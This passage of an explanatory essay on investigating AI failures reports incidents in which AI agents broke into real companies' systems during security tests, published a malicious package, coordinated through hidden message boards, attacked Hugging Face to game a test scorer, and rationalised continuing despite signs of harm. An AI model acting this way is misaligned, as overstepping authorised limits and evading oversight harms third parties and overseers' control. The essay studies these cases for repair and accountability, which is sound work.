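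| Reused outputs carried it into later training | Inferred from the creatures in GPT-5.5's training examples |

OpenAI could test the last link by training one model with the reused examples and another without them. To fix the problem, it removed the reward and filtered out the creature words at the same time. That was sensible if the aim was to get rid of goblins, but if they disappear from later models, nobody will know which change removed them.

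### Anthropic's first diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that three of its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, although the prompts said they had none.

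Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into the system of an unrelated company, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic based this judgment on the models' written reasoning, which mostly described their surroundings as simulated. It took the reasoning as a guide to what the models believed, and added that the belief was arguably reasonable given their prompts.

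The July post already contained evidence that didn't fit this diagnosis well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on.

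Critics soon interpreted the same facts differently. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a commentary on the July post, argued that the important failure was one of alignment and that two of the models had probably kept going by rationalising what they were doing. The commentator had no better access to the models' reasons than Anthropic did, so both accounts were interpretations.

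Anthropic moved towards the critics' position in stages. By August 31, it had named motivated reasoning and recklessness as causes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. The company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this position, according to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

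On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July diagnosis. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had said. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, tendencies to act against what developers or users intend. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

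### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. To find out whether the model could recognise signs of the real internet, researchers showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in three cases, or 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not mention whether it was real.

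Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies had not read the prompt that denied internet access, and anyone with good reason to think a situation is simulated should need more evidence that it is real. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. If the results were independent, ten of them would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 that the internet was real (2¹⁰/99), and the run contained 1,881 actions. The results were not independent, though, because a sufficiently complete simulation would produce all of them, and these exercises often include realistic details. So the comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it does not rule out that the model had good reason to discount them.

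The way the model's answers changed during the run is harder to defend. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in nearly 90% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero, although the model had kept encountering signs of the real internet. Then the software condensed the conversation for the second time to save space, and the share rose to about 40%. Condensing adds no evidence about the outside world, so the model's answers seem to have depended partly on its own earlier text.

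The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

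Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief. Anthropic concludes that there is some reason to doubt whether Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was entirely genuine, but it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The contradictions fit about as well with another possibility, that the model had no settled belief and produced whichever answer suited the question and the text before it.

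### What changed its behaviour

If the July diagnosis is right that Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was simulated, giving it reason to doubt this should have made it act less often. To test this, Anthropic chose two points in the run, edited the tool results just before them to look more real or more simulated, and resampled the next five turns.

At action 67, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Showing the model signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, whatever the researchers showed it. At action 58, when it had only been exploring, it acted outside the test environment more often, in 74% to 89% of reruns, but the researchers' edits again made no clear difference. In one rerun, the model wrote that it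 was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

This is the most damaging result for the July diagnosis, because the model's stated opinion changed a great deal while its behaviour hardly changed. It is still unclear whether the edits changed what the model believed or only what it wrote. At the end of the reruns, researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Signs of a real system raised the share of answers acknowledging this only from 10% to 17%, and the margins of error overlapped. A model that had come to think its target was real would presumably have acknowledged it more often.

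In another version, the researchers added one line to a tool result to tell Mythos 5 that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The model mostly stood down when the line ruled out a simulation, so the idea that it might be in one probably did matter. But that isn't enough to support the July account. Suppose a hunter sees a bush move, says there may be a person behind it, and raises his gun anyway. He lowers it only when somebody shouts that a person is there. He was prepared to fire without being sure he had found a deer, and most people would call that reckless.

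The added line may also have worked as a warning, whether or not it changed the model's beliefs. In a further experiment, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, without mentioning whether the internet was real.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
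| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder clearly caused the model to stop, but it lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it also contributed to the biased reasoning. The line about the public internet came immediately before the model's decision, so it had the same advantage as a reminder with no turns in between.

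A separate incident gives more direct evidence of recklessness. In July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the institute's finding that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked, it often acknowledged that it could do harm, but its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed this run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Telling the model the facts was evidently less effective here than in the PyPI reruns, so it would be unsafe to assume that it always stops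 once told the truth.

### Looking for doubts that the model did not write down

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's activations for signs that it privately thought the internet was real. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, the patterns for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The difference is small, and the model could have been unsure about something else in the sentence.

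The other tool was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions referred to something as real, although the surrounding text did not. For example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description was of a real one that had loaded.

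This looks like a hidden belief, but the tool sometimes invents claims, and without a matched control for the 19%, we can't tell how often it would do so here. The model had also just been reading output from real systems, most of which its own copies could identify as real. We would expect some trace of this in its activations even if the model didn't use it.

The researchers then applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a benign reading, which is that the descriptions may simply summarise the text. The model was writing out an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have carried on afterwards.

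Anthropic tried a control for this problem with the research model. That model often wrote that it would not proceed against a real target and then proceeded anyway, usually arguing that its target was simulated. Signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 such answers. They did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so a tool that only summarised the text would have produced the same result.

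Anthropic treats all these readings as weak evidence, but finds it notable that they point to the same conclusion as the model's inconsistent answers. This agreement strengthens the evidence slightly. It would be much stronger if a description changed when researchers altered the model's supposed belief, but not when they altered only the belief's wording.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

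Opus 4.7 could proceed without concluding that anything was simulated. When researchers paused its run and asked whether its target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered that it had authorisation to access the system 75% of the time. When researchers asked what the system was, its most common answer was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

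The researchers tested two possible causes: doubt about whether the company was real, and the lack of any clear prohibition. They did this by adding different text to the transcript just before the model's decisions.

| What the researchers added | Model only read pages or data | Model went further, for example by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
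| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as Anthropic expected, since the model already said the company was real, but a notice prohibiting the activity had a large effect. By the calculation used earlier for the support bot, such a notice would have prevented at least two thirds of the cases where the model engaged with the company at all, and at least nine tenths of those where it went beyond reading. These figures depend on a limited number of reruns, but the effect is clear.

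This explains part of what happened. Anthropic goes further and says that the model's actions appeared to depend on a belief that it had permission. In just 1.5% of reruns, the model questioned who owned the system and whether it had authorisation. When researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

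A person who believes she has permission to enter a building can usually say who gave it to her. Opus 4.7 may have believed it had permission, or it may never have considered the matter until someone asked, and then given the most plausible answer, as the shoppers did when asked about their stockings. On either reading, a prohibition should stop the model. The readings differ over whether it was mistaken about its permission or failed to check, and Anthropic says in its heading for this part of the analysis that it did not check.

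### Why the research model stopped

In July, the research model's behaviour seemed encouraging. Its intended target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model had gone on to attack an unrelated company. Before the attack, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic noted that the most recent of the three models had behaved best. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it would need more tests to be confident.

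When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the real company's name with a fictitious one, or making other identifying details look fake, reduced this to 0%. These reruns suggest that the model stopped because it came across a real company. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model generally stops when it comes across one, since in most reruns it didn't.

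How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the chance of stopping stays the same as a run continues, which the reruns did not measure. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If a run that fails to stop once is likely to keep failing, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

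The researchers also wrote sentences into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in 100% of reruns after a statement that the situation was real, in 14% after a neutral sentence, and in none after a statement that the internet was simulated. These effects are far larger than those Macar and colleagues found for most handwritten sentences, and they suggest that this model's conclusion about its surroundings strongly influenced what it did.

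The model had reached that conclusion in a biased way, though it was less biased than Mythos 5. While it was deciding whether the internet was real, it classed 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, classed 66% as real. The model repeated the mistake in 75% of replays of this period, concluding each time that it was in a simulation.

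Unlike Mythos 5, the research model readily admitted its bias. It agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also reversed its conclusion and said its environment was real. But the researchers had asked a leading question, which was whether it was biased to treat signs of a simulation as decisive while explaining away signs of reality. The admissions are therefore weaker evidence of bias than the comparison with the separate copy.

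Anthropic's later tests give some support to its July guess about newer models. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The tests are less informative about belief, because whenever a model did serious harm, it had correctly stated that at least part of the scene was fake.

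### The misconfiguration and the training

Anthropic can explain the role of the open internet connection. Records of the prompts and the environment show what the models were told and what they could reach, and without the connection they could not have entered a real company's system. But the connection explains only why the models attacked real systems rather than simulated ones, not why Mythos 5 carried on as the signs accumulated. In July, Anthropic used the misconfiguration to explain both.

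The design of the exercise contributed in another way, which researchers tested by telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone. It had no such option in the original run. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. Both conditions made the attacks that followed more likely, though they don't excuse them.

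Anthropic had less success in tracing the biased reasoning to training. It looked for a root cause, an earlier condition whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring. It found evidence for and against several candidates but could not identify a single root cause.

Training might have rewarded biased reasoning directly, as it rewarded goblins. An automated classifier flagged mild cases, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. If training had been rewarding the habit consistently, we would expect the rate to rise. The decline is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild form is related to what Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

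Perhaps the model instead learned that its surroundings are usually fake. Many training environments are simulations, so "this is simulated" is usually a correct conclusion there. In some computer tasks with no available solution, models then used that conclusion as an excuse. Mythos 5 once paid with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Episodes like this made up about 0.65% of a group of related tasks early in its training and 0.14% late in it. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but scored far better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's later test of biased reasoning, so the frequency of such episodes can't fully account for the difference between the two models.

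A third possible cause is that Anthropic left out training environments designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without. Staff suspected that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

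The evidence for this is better than for the other candidates because researchers changed the training itself. They continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, using more of these environments. A grader then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower was better.

| Version of the model | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
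| Midway through reinforcement learning | About 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | About 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | About 2.8 |

The additional environments clearly helped, at least on this test. But the comparison used a broader set than the one Anthropic had left out, so it overstates how much the original few would have helped. Scores also improved without the additional environments, so the rest of the training was already reducing the bias. The experiment shows how Anthropic could have made the behaviour rarer, but not where it came from.

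Finally, Anthropic suspected training environments that let a model cheat, and had tested their effect before the September assessment. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards without doing the task. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function, while the company's production models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that such environments can produce a model willing to do serious harm for the sake of a task. Anthropic only hypothesizes that the flawed environments that slipped into Mythos 5's training had this effect.

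### Checks from outside the company

Most of the evidence on the three main incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and chose the experiments. Its September assessment was less flattering to the company than its July one, which makes it more believable, but outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic assured the US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. He replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs, and that it had described follow-up experiments without giving him the results.

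Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with the September assessment, so readers can judge whether the model explained away the evidence. They can't easily repeat the reruns, because only approved organisations have access to Mythos 5.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is in a better position. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers all four incidents and includes transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Employees may also share confidential information with its investigators. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents. METR's findings on the incidents do not appear to be public yet. Anthropic acknowledges that its own researchers sometimes disagreed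 about what Mythos 5 believed, so METR's investigators may have to define belief before they can say what the model believed.

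## Repair, blame and prediction after a failure

When an AI system fails, the company that runs it often has to act before anyone has established the cause. An interpretation can be enough to decide what to repair, but not to assign blame. Even a well-tested explanation of one failure may be a poor basis for predicting what the model will do in other situations.

### Repairing without knowing the cause

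Suppose a shop's chatbot has emailed one customer's invoice to another. An engineer thinks the cause is either an ambiguous line in the system prompt (probability 0.6) or a fault in the tool that looks up addresses (probability 0.4). Each repair takes 10 hours of staff time and fixes only one cause. If the real cause isn't fixed, the chatbot will make the same mistake once more, and dealing with it will take 100 hours.

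| What she does | Hours on repairs | Expected hours on a repeat failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrites the line only | 10 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 50 |
| Repairs the tool only | 10 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 70 |
| Makes both repairs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Learns the cause, then repairs it | 10 | 0 | 10, plus the inquiry |

Without an inquiry, she should make both repairs. Learning the cause would save her only 10 hours, so she should spend at most 10 hours on an inquiry, even if it is certain to succeed.

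A less reliable inquiry is worth much less. Suppose a test identifies the right cause nine times out of ten. If it points to the system prompt, the probability that the prompt was responsible rises to about 93%, and she can skip the tool repair. If it points to the tool, there is still a 14% chance that the prompt was responsible, so she should make both repairs. On average the test reduces her expected time from 20 hours to 18.2, so she shouldn't spend more than 1.8 hours on it.

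An interpretation is enough here because she only needs to know that both causes are likely enough to be worth fixing, not which one is real. A repair is worth making if the probability of its cause, multiplied by the cost of a repeat, exceeds the cost of the repair. With these figures, any cause with a probability above 0.1 is worth fixing.

She would need to know more if the repairs took a long time. If each took 60 hours, making both would take 120, which is worse than doing nothing. Her best option without an inquiry would use up 100 hours, and knowing the cause would reduce this to 60, so an inquiry could be worth up to 40 hours of her time. She would also need to know more if the two repairs conflicted, for example if one called for longer instructions and the other for shorter ones.

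The true cause may also be missing from her list. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.2 to causes she hasn't thought of. Making both repairs then takes 20 hours, plus an expected 20 hours lost to a repeat failure. If an inquiry could find the missing cause, and repairing it also took 10 hours, the inquiry would be worth spending up to 30 hours on. A quicker precaution might be a rule in the shop's software that lets the chatbot send an invoice only to the address on the order, which would block the mistake whatever caused it.

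If the engineer makes several repairs at once, nobody will know afterwards which one worked, as with the goblins. This drawback, which the table leaves out, hardly matters if the shop has one chatbot. But if it has ten others with the same system prompt and different tools, the engineer has a good reason to find out which repair worked.

### Why accident investigators disagree about root causes

In the table, only one of the two causes is real, but many accidents require several things to go wrong together. If the chatbot would not have sent the wrong invoice without both the ambiguous line and the faulty tool, either repair would prevent a repeat, and the engineer could stop after 10 hours.

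In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that hospitals, power stations and similar systems have so many defences that a serious accident usually requires several small failures at once, each necessary but not enough on its own. He concluded that it is wrong to call any one of them the root cause, and that people do so because they want something specific to blame.

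After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines a "probable cause", often with contributing factors. It can usually draw on flight recorders, wreckage and tests, so many of its findings are explanations. The word "probable" is still useful because some findings rest on how well they fit the evidence.

Cook is right that the phrase "the root cause" is misleading when several conditions each pass the but-for test. Investigators can still say which condition is most worth changing. The engineer might repair the address tool first because the shop's other software uses it too. But the ambiguous line would still matter, because if it stays, the next fault in the tool could cause the same failure.

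Airlines and air forces have long sorted contributing factors by how far they lie from the accident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a system with four levels, which runs from a pilot's unsafe act, through the conditions that made it likely and the supervision of the crew, to the organisation's own processes. They propose a similar chain for AI agents, with three kinds of factor:

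- **System factors** are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, its system prompt and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

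The first two kinds largely overlap with CSET's list of places where a cause can lie. The third is closer to the failure itself and is easy to mistake for a claim about a mind. Ezell and colleagues use it only to describe visible flaws and suggest hypotheses, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

### What investigators need to see

In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. The email contained hidden instructions that Copilot's filters did not catch. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public record fits two accounts of what happened next. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have recognised the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway. Training it to recognise such instructions would help in the first case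 but not necessarily in the second.

They argue that investigators need three kinds of information to choose between such accounts. Activity logs should cover all inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software, including the chain of thought. System documentation should identify the exact version of the model and record recent changes to it, and investigators of severe incidents may need access to the model itself to rerun the failure. Tool records should include what the agent tried to do with each tool, any errors, and the tool's state before and after.

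Companies may not keep logs for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. These limits protect people's privacy, but if a customer reports a failure six weeks later, an interpretation may be all anyone can offer. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

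The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out what a report should contain. The third draft listed the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code, published in July 2025, kept both. Under it, companies should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The code still uses the term "root cause", which Cook rejected, but a company could meet the requirement by naming several contributing factors.

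### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

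OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on August 26. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. This was too much to read in the time available, so the researchers had AI agents search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn humans, and checked what they could by hand.

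They also tested whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the exact action that produced each one. The agent found the action for 93 of them. Their earlier drafts relied on about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI's check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who skipped this test could have written a convincing account of the attack without seeing most of it. Some of the records were also unreliable.

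Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would fail them unless they had used the specified weakness. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved that way. OpenAI's version of the test in fact checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

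To see how common this motive was, the researchers had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
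| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 cases must have had both of the top two reasons, since 97 had one and 89 had the other. Davidson was interested in this situation, where someone has two reasons for an act and may have acted on only one. The AI agent also chose a main reason for each case, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

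METR and Redwood wrote in their report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer, which is about as much as this evidence supports. But in a statement to the press, they called learning how the scorer worked "the main reason" for the attack, without qualification (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". It also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference matters for repair. If the agents wanted solutions, removing published solutions from the internet might have helped. If they wanted to fool the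 scorer, telling them truthfully how it worked might have prevented the attack, although they would probably have cheated by submitting the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI could help settle this by running the agents again with an accurate description of the scorer and counting how many still tried to break into outside systems. But the researchers could not do this with the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Their conclusion about motive is therefore an interpretation, though a strong one, because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going.

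### How independent the inquiry was

The AI agents that searched the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. It would have been useful to check at least a sample of its work with a different company's model.

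OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13, though agents had been using improvised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's systems after July 13. One of the seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The company could remove confidential information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in while drafting the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

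Critics online objected to calling an inquiry on these terms independent, and some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. They are right that an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill is in a weak position. But OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a far larger set of transcripts on the second return visit. The researchers also published a conclusion about motive that differed from OpenAI's.

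The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The August inquiry fell short of METR's July proposal in most respects.

| What METR called for | What the August inquiry had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents |
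| Complete transcripts | Over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

METR also suggested retraining models without parts of their training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would be the best way to test OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from. OpenAI's technical report says that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common during training runs that contributed to the internal model, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began when agents generalised from exercises where they were supposed to work together. These are reasonable interpretations,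 but OpenAI has not reported an experiment that removes those rewards or exercises.

### Why blame needs more than a likely story

An engineer who is unsure which of two causes produced a failure can repair both, but she can't fairly blame the people behind both. Suppose one colleague wrote the ambiguous line in the system prompt and another maintained the address tool. If only one of these caused the failure, blaming both colleagues means blaming one who didn't cause it. Blaming only the more likely one would be wrong four times in ten.

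Blame also depends on what people knew or intended, and the same harm can fit different states of mind. Someone who breaks into a building to steal and someone who enters it by mistake may leave the same footprints. Proving intent usually requires showing that a person acted in order to bring about a result or knew that it was practically certain, not just that they might have wanted it.

The Hugging Face transcripts contain better evidence than footprints. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so it at least represented the attack as unauthorised. OpenAI describes a less clear case, in which an agent hesitated because it had permission to attack only its assigned target, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The agent may have ignored a limit it had just recognised, or treated the message as permission. We would judge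 a person differently depending on which they did. But the law doesn't treat a model as a person who can be guilty, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company's responsibility is more likely to depend on whether it was negligent.

A negligence claim generally has to show that someone had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Each part needs its own evidence. OpenAI's technical report gives some of it:

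- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- **June 27:** After an automated alert, staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and made repairs.
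- **July 7:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **July 19:** Another alert led to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the report as an account of a failure to respond. That reading fits these dates well but doesn't establish negligence. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Investigators would need to know who had the information in June, what they passed on, and what a careful company would have done with it at the time. This is hard to judge in hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after an attack may have arrived among hundreds of harmless ones.

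Only OpenAI's blog post comes close to admitting a fault, by saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The company's technical report says instead that, with hindsight, they "could have".

The claim that better care would have prevented the harm also needs support. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company did not run such monitors on these tests, and it has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, so the system it had in July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who investigated one let the test continue.

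CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't easily judge how clearly the company told the agents what was forbidden.

### What one failure tells us about the next

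An explanation of a particular failure can be correct but of little use for prediction. If an engineer proves that a wrong price in a database caused the chatbot's £60 refund, she can predict that the same price will cause the same mistake again, but she has learned almost nothing about how the chatbot treats angry customers or forged receipts. To predict that, she needs a general claim about how its behaviour changes with the situation.

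The figures from the Hugging Face attack don't reliably predict how often copies of these models would join an attack if they got the chance. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 700 took part. Even if the total was only 20,000, that is 3.5%. This lower figure isn't a reliable forecast either, because most of the other agents never found the message board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

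Other agents seem to have influenced the decision to join. One agent wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking. A test of a single agent would miss this influence.

The models' behaviour also depended on how OpenAI had set them up. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that the July figures overstate the risk to ordinary customers, but the risk may not be negligible. If a model attacked outside systems in one of every 50 test runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000, or about 200 attacks in a million similar runs.

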